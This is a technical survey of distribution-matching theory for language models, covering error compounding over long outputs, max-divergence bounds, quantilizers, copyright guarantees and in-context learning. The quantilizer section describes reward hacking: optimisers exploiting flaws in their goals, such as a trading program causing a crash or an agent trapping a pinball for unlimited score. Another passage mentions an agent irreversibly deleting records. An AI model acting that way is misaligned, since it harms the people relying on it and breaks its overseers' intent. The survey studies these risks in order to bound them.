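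A bound that doesn't depend on the answer's length can still be vacuous. If we count every setting of a billion 16-bit weights as a separate candidate, log|Π| is about 11 billion, and the bound on total variation distance drops below 1 only after about 22 billion demonstrations. Finer ways of measuring a class of models may give a tighter bound.

Foster and colleagues tested their theory on learners with the same network design as the expert, so that realisability held. For a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow significantly with length. In a small language task that required closing brackets in the right order, the learner did worse on longer sequences. The researchers thought this was because the expert needed a more complex network to produce longer sequences, which gave the learner more to learn.

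### When no candidate matches the target

Realisability probably fails for real text. In this case, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) find in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that error can again grow with the answer's length, T. Even if the best candidate has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the target, next-token training with log loss can choose one whose squared distance is of order ε²T, up to the point where the bound becomes trivial.

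A model can have lower log loss than another and still be further from the target distribution in total variation (TV). Suppose all training texts are 2,000 tokens long and 1% of them are gibberish. Model A matches the target on normal text but has a divergence of 1 nat per token on gibberish, which averages out to 20 nats per text over the whole training set. Model B matches the target on gibberish but is off by 0.005 nats per token on normal text, or about 10 nats per text. B therefore has the lower log loss. But A's errors are confined to 1% of texts, so its TV from the target is at most 0.01, while B's could be close to 1.

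Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that minimises a sum of token-by-token losses can lose a factor proportional to length in this way. Their general proof uses examples in which the best candidate's error is exponentially small, so it doesn't establish how large the factor must be for other losses at realistic error levels. Another method, the ρ-estimator, compares candidates on whole sequences and caps how much any one sequence can count. It loses only a constant factor but requires too much computation to use in practice. The obstacle seems to be computation rather than a lack of data, because under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can match the ρ-estimator even for simple linear models.

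### Drift in generated text

These are worst cases. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how uncertain models were about the next word as they continued their own text, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a perplexity of 23.7 on real text. The equivalent figure for its own long generations was 61.2, so its text became much more random than the text it had learned from. Braverman, Chen and colleagues also proved that if the KL divergence per token is ε, this gap can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon T}$ in the worst case.

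Larger base models still drift over long passages. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, had models from four families, with up to about 70 billion parameters, write continuations of up to 1,024 tokens. The models' loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly over the course of a passage, while their uncertainty about their own text kept rising. The fitted trend implies that the gap between the two is only about 11% smaller in a model ten times as large for Wikipedia articles and stories, but roughly half as large for computer code. Cao and colleagues suggest that ordinary text contains so many rare words and ideas that a model keeps producing things it saw only once in training, which disrupt the text that follows, and that their code data had fewer of these.

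Chatbots can write long, coherent answers anyway, partly because developers alter the model's output distribution. In the same experiments, lowering the temperature and training on instructions both made the text less random and increased the loss on human text. Some of the largest instruction-tuned models were less random than they should be. In this case, a model further from the distribution of human text, as measured by forward KL, writes better long answers.

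### Must accuracy decay exponentially?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that language models that write one token after another are doomed because their errors compound. In slides described in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he concludes that such models can't be made factual or controllable. He argues that if each token independently has probability $e$ of being a fatal mistake, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that this probability halves about every 70 tokens when $e$ is 1%, and about every 700 when $e$ is 0.1%.

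The same formula has a different meaning in the theory of TV. If the next-token TV is at most δ after every possible beginning, the draws of the model and the target can be paired so that they agree at each step with probability at least $1-\delta$. The two answers are then identical with probability at least $(1-\delta)^T$. This lower bound on word-for-word agreement does not give the upper bound on correctness that LeCun's argument needs, because an answer can differ from the target's and still be correct.

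Miranda accepts the algebra but notes that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and a model that can't recover from its errors. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption.

The error rate probably varies across tokens, because most are easy to predict and matter little to the answer. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) that reliability depends on a small number of decision points. If a 2,000-token answer has 20 of them and each goes wrong 1% of the time, the answer is correct 82% of the time. If all 2,000 tokens carried the same 1% risk, it would be correct about twice in a billion. On this account, a longer answer is less likely to be correct only if it contains more decision points.

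Independence also fails in tests, but often in a way that makes long outputs worse than independence would predict. *LongProc* (2025) had models carry out long procedures in writing and extrapolated from their accuracy at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. A constant error rate fitted a few cases, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro on two tasks, but the models generally made more errors per entry as outputs got longer. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks was nearly perfect up to a certain length and then dropped to zero faster than an exponential would.

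One likely cause is that models build on their own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined failed attempts at three agent benchmarks and judged that this contributed to roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research and tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These are estimates because whether a given step was wrong is often a matter of opinion.

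The third assumption, that errors are permanent, is the weakest. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* points out that a model reasoning step by step can reach a wrong answer, notice, and correct it, so the probability of error can go down as well as up. In Miranda's simple alternative model, a system that has gone off track has some chance of returning at each step. If it has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and a 10% chance of returning, it will be on track about 91% of the time however long it runs. Under the exponential formula, its chance of still being right after 1,000 steps would be about 1 in 23,000. Recovery is more likely when something outside the model checks its work, such as a proof checker that rejects invalid steps. Miranda leaves it to experiment to determine whether real systems fit this model better.

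*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This assumption is unrealistic for a mathematical problem where only the final answer counts, but much more reasonable when the behaviour in question is an event that must never happen. An agent that deletes a company's only copy of its records can't restore them by noticing the mistake. If each step carries an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of such an act, the chance of at least one in 10,000 steps is 9.5%.

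## Can a stricter distance rule out rare bad outputs?

A limit on max-divergence carries over from single outputs to whole sets of them. If the max-divergence of a model $Q$ from its target $P$ is at most $k$ bits, then $Q(y) \le 2^k P(y)$ for every output $y$. Adding this up over the outputs in any set $A$ gives

$$Q(A) = \sum_{y \in A} Q(y) \;\le\; \sum_{y \in A} 2^k P(y) = 2^k P(A).$$

Suppose $k$ is 3 and the target gives out dangerous instructions once in a billion answers. The model then does so at most eight times in a billion, whereas a TV of 0.01 would allow it to do so about once in a hundred. The bound on $k$ also means that the model never does anything the target never does.

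The same sum also bounds expected harm. If $c(y) \ge 0$ is the harm that output $y$ does, the model's expected harm is at most $2^k$ times the target's. Unlike the TV bound, this one needs no cap on how harmful a single output can be, because a catastrophic output is at most $2^k$ times as likely under the model as under the target.

The bound is much weaker for common behaviour. If a target refuses 30% of the time, a model that never refuses can have a max-divergence of only 0.51 bits from it, because the probability of answering rises only from 0.7 to 1. At 3 bits, the TV between a model and its target can be as high as 0.875. A small $k$ therefore stops rare harms from becoming common, but it doesn't guarantee that the model keeps the target's good behaviour.

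### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this idea to choosing actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a program that tries to make money on the stock market and whose goal ignores whether it causes a crash. A program that always picks the highest-scoring action will find such flaws in its goal. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks actions by expected score and samples from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities.

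No action can then become more than $1/q$ times as likely as in the base distribution, so the max-divergence is at most $\log_2(1/q)$. A quantilizer drawing from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one drawing from the top 1% has at most 100 times. Suppose human traders would choose a crash-causing trade once in a million decisions, and that trade happens to score highest. A maximiser would choose it every time, while a 1% quantilizer would choose it at most once in 10,000 decisions.

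Taylor also proved that, for a given cap on the probability ratio, no other strategy gets a higher expected score. The online post *When to use quantilization* explains that the cap matters because all of the hidden harm might lie in an action that a strategy makes much more likely than the base distribution does. Agents that maximise a weighted sum of their score and a bonus for ordinary behaviour have the same problem, because they tend to settle on one fixed action.

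*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee fails if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good. Suppose half of the actions people take have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half have a hidden cost of 100. The benefits and costs cancel out on average, but if the harmful actions score higher, a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ takes only those and loses 100 each time. With no limit on hidden benefits or costs, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

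Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a pinball game, a player can score without limit by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in every task, and the quantilizers did better on the true goal. They clearly beat plain imitation in only one task, a hopping robot, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was pinball, the only task that met the theorem's assumption. The theorem also assumes that the quantilizer knows the base distribution exactly, but Carey's programs had to learn it from recorded games.

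Repeated decisions are a bigger problem because the ratios multiply. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and a person takes each one a tenth of the time, so people cause the disaster once in ten billion attempts. If each action is in the top tenth at its step, a 10% quantilizer causes the disaster every time. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but it assumes that costs are independent, which rules out some ways that harmless steps can combine into harm.

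### Near access-freeness

Researchers have worked out multiplicative bounds for language models in most detail for copyright. Under US law, a copyright holder who sues must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Vyas and colleagues turn this into a condition on a model's probabilities, called near access-freeness, with their "safe" models as the targets. A model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt and every copyrighted work $C$, its max-divergence from the safe model trained without $C$ is at most $k$ bits. It follows that

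$$p(\text{output similar to } C \mid x) \;\le\; 2^{k} \cdot \mathrm{safe}_C(\text{output similar to } C \mid x).$$

The safe model could reproduce $C$ only by coincidence, and the chance shrinks exponentially with the length of the work. If the safe model gives each token of a 100-token passage a probability of 1/8, the whole passage has probability $2^{-300}$. Even if $k$ is 20 bits, which allows the model to be about a million times more likely than the safe model to print the passage, its probability of doing so is at most $2^{-280}$.

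Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical, so Vyas and colleagues train only two. They split the data so that each copyrighted work is in one half at most, and train a model on each half. Whichever work one asks about, at least one of the two models, $q_1$ and $q_2$, has never seen it. The combined model gives each output the smaller of their two probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1:

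$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y \mid x),\, q_2(y \mid x)\}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $Z$ is the overlap between the two distributions, which equals $1 - \mathrm{TV}(q_1, q_2)$. Since the smaller probability is never more than either one, $p(y \mid x)$ is at most $q_1(y \mid x)/Z$ and at most $q_2(y \mid x)/Z$. The max-divergence from both models is therefore at most

$$k = -\log_2\big(1 - \mathrm{TV}(q_1, q_2)\big).$$

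Suppose the first model prints one poem from its half of the data 50% of the time, and the second prints a different poem from its own half 50% of the time. Otherwise, both draw from the same ordinary distribution, which contains neither poem. The TV between them is 0.5, so $k$ is one bit. Each poem has probability 0.5 under one model and 0 under the other. The combined model takes the smaller value, so it never prints either poem. The ordinary distribution has weight 0.5 in both models, and rescaling raises this to 1, so the combined model always draws from it.

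One can sample from the combined model by drawing an answer from $q_1$ and accepting it with probability $q_2/q_1$, or with certainty if that ratio is above 1. Each accepted answer takes $1/(1-\mathrm{TV})$ draws on average. At a TV of 0.99, that is 100 draws, although $k$ is still only 6.6 bits. The two models' distributions over long answers can easily be much further apart than that, so Vyas and colleagues applied the rule one token at a time in their language experiment.

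The combined models had slightly lower loss than the models they came from. In the larger pair, with 350 million parameters each, the average $k$ per token was 7% of the next-token entropy. If a passage is about as unpredictable as average text and $k$ stays near its average, the limit on the probability of copying still falls exponentially with the passage's length.

A large $k$ can also be acceptable if the safe probability is small enough. Vyas and colleagues trained an image model on small pictures plus many copies of two images that stood in for copyrighted works. They rejected any output that the model made more than $2^{500}$ times as likely as at least one of the two models trained on half the data did. This removed 3.5% of outputs, and neither image appeared among 2,000 samples. A factor of $2^{500}$ is about $10^{150}$, but they estimate that a safe model would produce any exact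 image with probability of only about $2^{-7680}$, which puts the limit below $2^{-7000}$. That limit applies only to exact copies, while a court would also care about images that are merely similar.

### How a model can meet the definition and still copy

Aloni Cohen's *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* proves that near access-free models can still reproduce their training data word for word. The definition protects a user who sends a single prompt written independently of the training data, but it can fail when the prompt depends on that data or when the user sends many prompts.

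Copyright protects an author's expression but not the ideas, so a prompt may describe a book's plot and themes without containing any of its wording. A training method could make a model recite a book whenever a prompt describes the book's ideas. Of the two half-data models, the one trained on the book would then recite it with certainty, while the other might give that exact text a probability of $2^{-300}$. The smaller of the two probabilities would be $2^{-300}$ for the book and zero for every other text, so after rescaling, the combined model would also recite the book with certainty.

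This doesn't contradict the theorem by Vyas and colleagues. The overlap between the two models is $2^{-300}$, so $k$ for this prompt is 300 bits, and the limit on the probability of copying is $2^{300} \times 2^{-300} = 1$. In the example of the two poems, the models shared an ordinary distribution that remained once the poems were removed, but here they share only the tiny probability that the second model gives to the book. An average $k$ of 7% of the entropy doesn't rule this out, because $k$ can be far above average on the few prompts where one model has memorised the continuation.

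Even if every prompt meets the same small bound $k$, the divergences over $n$ prompts can add up to $nk$ bits. Aloni Cohen constructs a model whose answers are close to coin flips but also carry information about the training data. With $k$ at one bit, each answer can reveal one bit of a stored text, since a fair coin would have given the same answer half the time. Recovering 1,000 characters stored at eight bits each takes 8,000 prompts. With a smaller $k$, the answers are only slightly biased, so the user must repeat each question and take the majority answer. At $k = 0.01$, learning one bit with 99% confidence takes about 110,000 answers. The number of prompts still grows only polynomially with the length of the data and with $1/k$.

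Using a model often is less of a problem than combining its answers. Suppose again that $k$ is 3 and that the safe model copies a given work with probability one in a billion on every prompt a person sends. The chance that at least one of a million answers copies the work is at most a million times eight in a billion, or 0.8%. In Cohen's construction, by contrast, no single answer is similar to anything in the training data. The copy appears only when the user combines the answers, and a limit on each answer doesn't prevent that.

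Cohen designed these training methods to fail, and says that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. Some evidence suggests that more ordinary models can fail too. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi tested a version of the rejection method on an image model. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* reports that when the prompt was a work's original caption, a single draw gave an infringing image 0.40% of the time, and repeated draws raised this to 13.64%. With prompts optimised for copying, the rate was 8.52% for a single draw and 77.36% for repeated draws. Cohen considers the single-draw figures more worrying, because the prompts were only a few words long and contained nothing that copyright protects. However, the tested method differed from the original, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it.

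Other tests were more favourable. In *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) repeated 600 training samples 40 times each to encourage memorisation, then prompted models with the first ten tokens. Combining two models token by token made the outputs noticeably less similar to the memorised text.

### Clean-room protection

Near access-freeness compares one answer from the model with one answer from a safe model, so its guarantee leaves out the person who writes the prompts and uses the answers. Aloni Cohen's replacement definition includes that person. It is named after clean-room reverse engineering, in which a team builds a compatible product from a description of what the original does, without seeing the original.

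A user is β-blameless if, for every copyrighted work, the probability that they would copy it is at most β when they behave as they normally would but use a model whose training data contained neither that work nor anything derived from it. The same limit also covers all the works that the original data gave no access to. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has a probability of at most κ of copying any copyrighted work with the real model. These probabilities apply to the user's finished work, after any number of prompts and revisions. A user who pastes in a novel and asks for a copy isn't blameless, so the definition doesn't protect them.

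One way to satisfy this definition is differential privacy, a condition on training in which random noise hides the influence of any one item of data. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one item. For any set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[\mathrm{Train}(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathrm{Train}(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

When δ is zero, this is a max-divergence bound on the trained model. Anything a user later does with the model counts as processing, which can't increase the divergence, so the same ε covers any number of prompts. Chen, Kairouz and colleagues contrast this with adding noise to each answer, where many answers together can reveal the private data.

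Cohen's theorem also requires a "golden" dataset, in which no two items derive from the same copyrighted work. Such a dataset could contain the *Abbey Road* album cover or a parody of it, but not both. It could contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, which is out of copyright. Let $N$ be the number of copyrighted works that the data gives access to. Removing any one of these works takes out a single item, so a blameless user's chance of copying it rises from at most β to at most $e^{\varepsilon}\beta + \delta$. For all works outside the data, the real and imaginary settings are identical, so the total chance of copying any of them is still at most β. Adding these up gives

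$$\kappa = (e^{\varepsilon}N + 1)\,\beta + N\delta.$$

For a dataset of 20,000 works with ε = 1, δ = 0 and a β of one in a billion, the risk is at most about 1 in 18,000. A δ of one in a million would add 2 percentage points, so δ has to be extremely small. Cohen also considers 200,000 works with ε = 5. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk would need a β of about three in a billion. The paper gives about one in a million, which seems to leave out the factor $e^5$. Cohen guesses that a careful user can achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, so the theorem guarantees little at this scale. Adding up the risks for all $N$ works is probably too pessimistic, though, since a photograph of a bird, for example, won't resemble the Cat in the Hat.

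### Practical and legal objections

Removing exact duplicates isn't enough to make a dataset golden. Quotations, parodies and licensed adaptations also count as repeats of a work, and deciding whether an item derives from a particular work takes legal judgement. If ten items contain the same passage, all ten must be removed to remove it, and the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{10\varepsilon}$, or about 22,000 when ε is 1. Near access-freeness has a similar weakness, because it requires a safe model trained on no version of the work. Vyas and colleagues can handle a work that appears in up to $m$ items by training $m+1$ models on separate parts of the data, but this becomes expensive as $m$ grows. Cohen thinks it is feasible to build a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items, which might be enough to fine-tune a model, but hopeless to build one large enough to train a base model.

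Differential privacy also tends to make models worse, and Chen, Kairouz and colleagues found the loss in quality significant when they used it to achieve near access-freeness. They also object that near access-freeness depends on the choice of safe model. A company with more resources could train a better safe model and report a smaller $k$ without changing the product.

Some legal scholars reject the reasoning behind near access-freeness altogether. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* quotes Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who argue that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that this defence wouldn't work, and thinks any protection must come from making similar outputs unlikely. Elkin-Koren and colleagues object that such conditions are too strict, because they restrict ideas and fair use, and also too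 lenient when many items contain the same protected text. Cohen accepts both points but prefers conditions that are too strict, since ones that are too lenient wouldn't prevent infringement.

Blamelessness is the hardest condition to check. Courts generally treat infringement as a strict liability matter, so a user might be liable without having done anything wrong. Even users can't verify their own β, because it depends on what they would have written with a model that doesn't exist. Cohen admits having no good argument that people can keep β small, except that they manage to avoid copying every day. Cohen therefore proposes that the model's provider should pay for infringement whenever the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts can check.

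## When do examples in a prompt lead a model to the right task?

People put examples in a prompt hoping to lead the model to the right task. Xie and colleagues proved that this works under certain conditions, but their theorem guarantees less than it first appears to.

### How examples single out a task

Xie and colleagues treat each training document as the output of a hidden Markov model, which is a chain of unseen states. Each state depends only on the one before it and emits one token. In a short biography, the states might stand for a name, a nationality and an occupation. The document's concept, written θ, sets the probabilities of moving between states. The training text is a mixture of such models, so a language model must estimate a document's concept to predict its next token well.

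A prompt is a different kind of text. It contains $n$ examples of $k$ tokens each, all generated independently under one concept $\theta^*$, with a delimiter such as a line break between them, and then a test input. Real biographies almost never go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is improbable under every concept, including the right one. What matters is how improbable it is under $\theta^*$ compared with the rivals. By Bayes' rule, the prompt multiplies the weight of a rival θ, relative to that of $\theta^*$, by

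$$\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)} = e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)}, \qquad \text{where } r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)}.$$

If $r_n$ is −0.5, twenty examples cut the rival's relative weight by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The proof must show that $r_n$ ends up below zero for every rival.

The tokens within an example favour $\theta^*$ on average, but the unnatural joins between examples may favour a rival. Xie and colleagues call the task distinguishable if the evidence within an example outweighs the largest possible error at the joins, for every rival θ:

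$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta) \;>\; \log\frac{1}{c_8} + 2\log\frac{c_2}{c_1} + \log\frac{c_4}{c_3}.$$

$\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the average forward KL divergence between the prompt's distribution and the rival's at the $j$-th token of an example. Every hidden state has at least probability $c_8$ of starting a document. The chance of moving to a delimiter is at least $c_1$ under the right concept and at most $c_2$ under any other, and the chance of starting a document with one is between $c_3$ and $c_4$. Suppose $c_2$ is twice $c_1$, $c_3$ equals $c_4$, and $c_8$ is 0.1. The right-hand side is then 3.7 nats. If $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is half a nat at every token, an example needs at least eight tokens to satisfy the inequality.

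By Theorem 1, if the task is distinguishable, the most likely answer under the training distribution becomes the most likely answer under the task as the number of examples goes to infinity. The error rate of a model that always gives its most likely answer then falls to the lowest any predictor could achieve.

The theorem doesn't show that the whole distribution of answers matches the task's. If the task gives "Polish" a probability of 0.9 and the model settles at 0.51, the theorem's conclusion still holds, although the total variation distance is at least 0.39. Greedy decoding would give the task's most likely answer every time, but a user who samples would get a different answer 49% of the time instead of 10%. The proof requires the model's and the task's distributions to be fairly close at the start of each example, but it doesn't show that the remaining difference disappears.

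The theorem also gives no rate in the number of examples, so it guarantees nothing about a prompt with five or fifty of them. Xie and colleagues do prove a rate in the length of the examples, $k$, for the case where some rivals are too similar to the task to meet the condition. Such rivals give nearly the same answers as the task, so confusing them with it adds little error, and that error shrinks as the examples get longer. They describe the decline as roughly $1/k$, but for long examples the function in their bound behaves like a square root, so the decline is closer to $1/\sqrt{k}$.

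### What the theorem assumes

| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The model fits its training distribution exactly | The theorem describes the training distribution, and the model may answer differently |
| The task is among the concepts behind the training data (realisability) | The examples can only favour whichever wrong concept fits best |
| Delimiters mark the ends of examples and are not much likelier under one concept than another | Each delimiter counts as evidence for a rival, and together they can outweigh the examples |
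| Examples begin in roughly the way that text after a delimiter does | The most likely answer can be wrong even when the examples have singled out the right concept |
| Every transition between hidden states is possible under the right concept | A single "impossible" join gives the right concept a probability of zero, and no later example can restore it |

The assumptions of exact fit and realisability are the hardest to accept for a real language model. Xie and colleagues tested both on GINC, a set of 1,000 artificial documents that they generated from five concepts, with about 10 million tokens in total. They trained small transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory) and gave them prompts with up to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long. The correct answer was always the task's most likely one, so a perfect score was possible.

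These models fitted the training distribution only approximately, yet their accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, as the theory predicts. This improvement depended on training with a mixture of concepts. A transformer trained on a single concept got no better with more examples, and neither did one trained on random transitions, even though its training data contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. In-context learning also failed when Xie and colleagues broke the realisability condition by building prompts from five new concepts.

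Some results went beyond the theory. Larger transformers did better in context even at the same training loss. The order of the examples also mattered. When Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of each of ten sets of four examples, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points within a set. The examples were independent draws, so their order carried no information about the task. In one setting with more predictable text, a model did worse with a few examples than with none and recovered as the number grew. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar format lowered accuracy at first. The theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many examples, so it does not cover this dip.

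### How fast the error falls

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, by Tomoya Wakayama and Taiji Suzuki, drops the assumption of exact fit and gives rates. The tasks are regression problems, in which the model predicts a number. To generate a prompt, one picks a type of task (such as linear functions), then a function $f$ of that type, and then a series of random inputs with noisy values of $f$. The model sees these examples and predicts $f$ at a new input. Its risk is its average squared error.

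For a given prompt, let $m$ be the average of $f$ at the new input under the posterior, the probabilities of the possible functions given the examples, and let $v$ be its variance. If the model answers $M$, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-M)^2\big] = (M-m)^2 + v,$$

because the cross term $2(m-M)\,\mathbb{E}[f-m]$ is zero. Averaging over prompts gives the paper's main identity: risk equals Bayes gap plus posterior variance. The Bayes gap is the mean squared distance between the model's answer and $m$, which is the answer of the Bayes-optimal predictor. Better training can shrink it. The posterior variance is the same for every model, and only more examples in the prompt can reduce it.

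Suppose the examples leave a 90% chance that the right value is 3 and a 10% chance that it is 8. The Bayes-optimal answer is the average, 3.5, and the posterior variance is 2.25. A model that answers 4 has an expected squared error of 2.5, of which 0.25 is its Bayes gap. A Bayes gap of zero would mean only that the model answers 3.5, which is certainly wrong, so it would tell us little about a distribution of answers.

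For a model trained on $N$ prompts of $p$ examples each, Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the expected Bayes gap is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

$$m_f^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m_f}{pN} + \frac{1}{N}.$$

Here $m_f$ is the number of features the network learns, $d$ is one more than the number of input variables, and α, at most 1, measures how smoothly the Bayes-optimal answer changes with the examples. More features allow a closer approximation but need more data to fit. With the best choice of $m_f$, the bound becomes $(pN)^{-2\alpha/(d+2\alpha)} + 1/N$. If α is 1, training on a hundred times as many prompts reduces the bound tenfold with one input variable, but only by about a third with 19.

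Xie and colleagues do not give a rate in the number of examples, but another theorem does. The posterior variance after $k$ examples is at most the error that the best method would have if it knew the type of task, plus a term for identifying the type, which shrinks exponentially in $k$. This requires each example to favour the true type over every other by some minimum amount on average. Suppose there are two equally likely types, the functions have values between −1 and 1, and each example supplies one nat of evidence with normally distributed noise. The identification term is then $5(e^{-k/2} + e^{-k/16})$. No variance can exceed 1 here, so these constants make the bound vacuous until the prompt has at least 26 examples.

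Wakayama and Suzuki trained a GPT-2-style transformer on a mixture of linear and non-linear functions for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal answer exactly. With enough training, the model's error was close to that of the Bayes-optimal predictor, and after a few examples in the prompt it approached the error of a predictor given the type of function in advance. The Bayes gap also depended on $p$ and $N$ together, as the theorem suggests. A formula combining the two explained 91% of the variation in the measured gaps, while formulas with either one alone explained at most 3%.

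When the inputs in use differ from those in training, the Bayes gap can grow by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of prompts. This is the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. The bound doesn't apply if the tasks themselves change, as in the test with five new concepts.

The bound on the Bayes gap also assumes a simplified transformer with uniform attention, which takes an equally weighted average of the examples, so their order can't affect its answer. This fits the theory, in which the examples are independent once the task is fixed. But the GINC models were sensitive to order, and the lines of a real conversation depend on each other. The paper argues that language models train on so much text that their Bayes gap is essentially gone, leaving only the posterior variance. That may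 be too optimistic, since it treats users' prompts as further draws from the training mixture.

### Targets that no prompt can reach

A prompt can't make even a Bayes-optimal predictor imitate every target. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) examine which targets a prompt can reach. If the target is a single task in the training mixture, a long enough prompt will work, because it can concentrate the posterior on that task until the other tasks barely affect the predictions.

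Suppose a model has trained on flips of coins whose biases (their chances of landing heads) were spread evenly between 0 and 1. After $h$ heads in $t$ flips, the Bayes-optimal probability of heads on the next flip is $(h+1)/(t+2)$. If the target is a coin with bias 0.2 and there is no prompt, the forward KL divergence between the target and these predictions over the next fifty flips is about 1.5 nats. A prompt of 100 flips with 20 heads reduces it to roughly 0.04 nats, and one of 1,000 flips with 200 heads reduces it to less than 0.001. No training coin needs to have had a bias of exactly 0.2, because the training biases were spread evenly over the whole range.

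Now let the target be an equal mixture. Someone picks a coin with bias 0.2 or 0.8, each with probability one half, and uses it for the whole sequence. After 8 heads in 10 flips, the odds are $4^6$, or 4,096, to 1 that the coin has bias 0.8, so the target's probability of heads on the next flip is 0.80. The model without a prompt gives (8+1)/(10+2) = 0.75.

Prompting the model with a balanced sample of five heads and five tails moves it further from the target. The model treats all the flips as coming from a single coin, and the even split suggests that this coin is fair. After the same 8 heads in 10 new flips, its probability of heads is (5+8+1)/(10+10+2), or about 0.64. Over fifty flips, the KL divergence from the target is about 0.8 nats without a prompt and about 1.7 with the balanced one. Before the first new flip, the target, the model with the prompt and the model without it all give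 heads a probability of exactly one half, so a token-level comparison at that point would show no error.

Genewein and colleagues prove that no sequence of flips can fix this. If the model starts from an even spread over biases, its posterior after any prompt has a single peak, while matching the target requires two. The posterior also narrows as the prompt gets longer. There are exceptions, such as a model whose training coins all had one of two biases, since a balanced prompt leaves both possible. In theory, a predictor that covers every computable process can be prompted to match any computable target, but the prompt may have to be extremely long. Prompts also fail for tasks that require behaviour unlike anything in the training mixture, though Genewein and colleagues note that it is hard to say what counts as new for a model trained on much of the internet.

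A similar problem could arise with text. Suppose a model is meant to imitate a group of writers, half of whom always use British spelling and half American. If the prompt includes examples of both, the model may mix the two within one document, which none of the writers would do.

These proofs cover prompts made of ordinary tokens, whereas a soft prompt consists of vectors that an algorithm has tuned and that need not correspond to any text. Genewein and colleagues trained a small transformer and an LSTM on flips of coins with evenly spread biases, then tried to adapt the models to a single coin and to a mixture of two coins. For the single coin, which had bias 0.2, a soft prompt of six vectors produced optimal predictions, but the best prompt of six real flips did not. For the two-coin mixture, soft prompts improved the predictions but did not make them optimal, even with 25 vectors.

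Tuning all the weights made both networks optimal on the mixture. LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and takes less compute, did the same for the transformer. Any claim that prompts can replace fine-tuning must therefore restrict the target. The limit on soft prompts is only an experimental finding, and a soft prompt brought even an untrained transformer fairly close to the mixture for sequences no longer than those used in tuning.

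### Are real models Bayesian?

The theory describes a Bayes-optimal predictor, so it applies to a language model only as far as the model behaves like one. Any Bayesian predictor of data whose order doesn't matter has the martingale property, which means that if it generates further data from its own predictions, its prediction should stay the same on average. For example, suppose a predictor starts by treating every possible probability of heads as equally likely. After 8 heads in 10 flips, it gives heads a probability of 0.75. If it generates the next flip itself, its estimate rises to 10/13 after heads and falls to 9/13 after tails. Weighted by the probabilities of those two flips, 0.75 and 0.25, the estimates average exactly 0.75.

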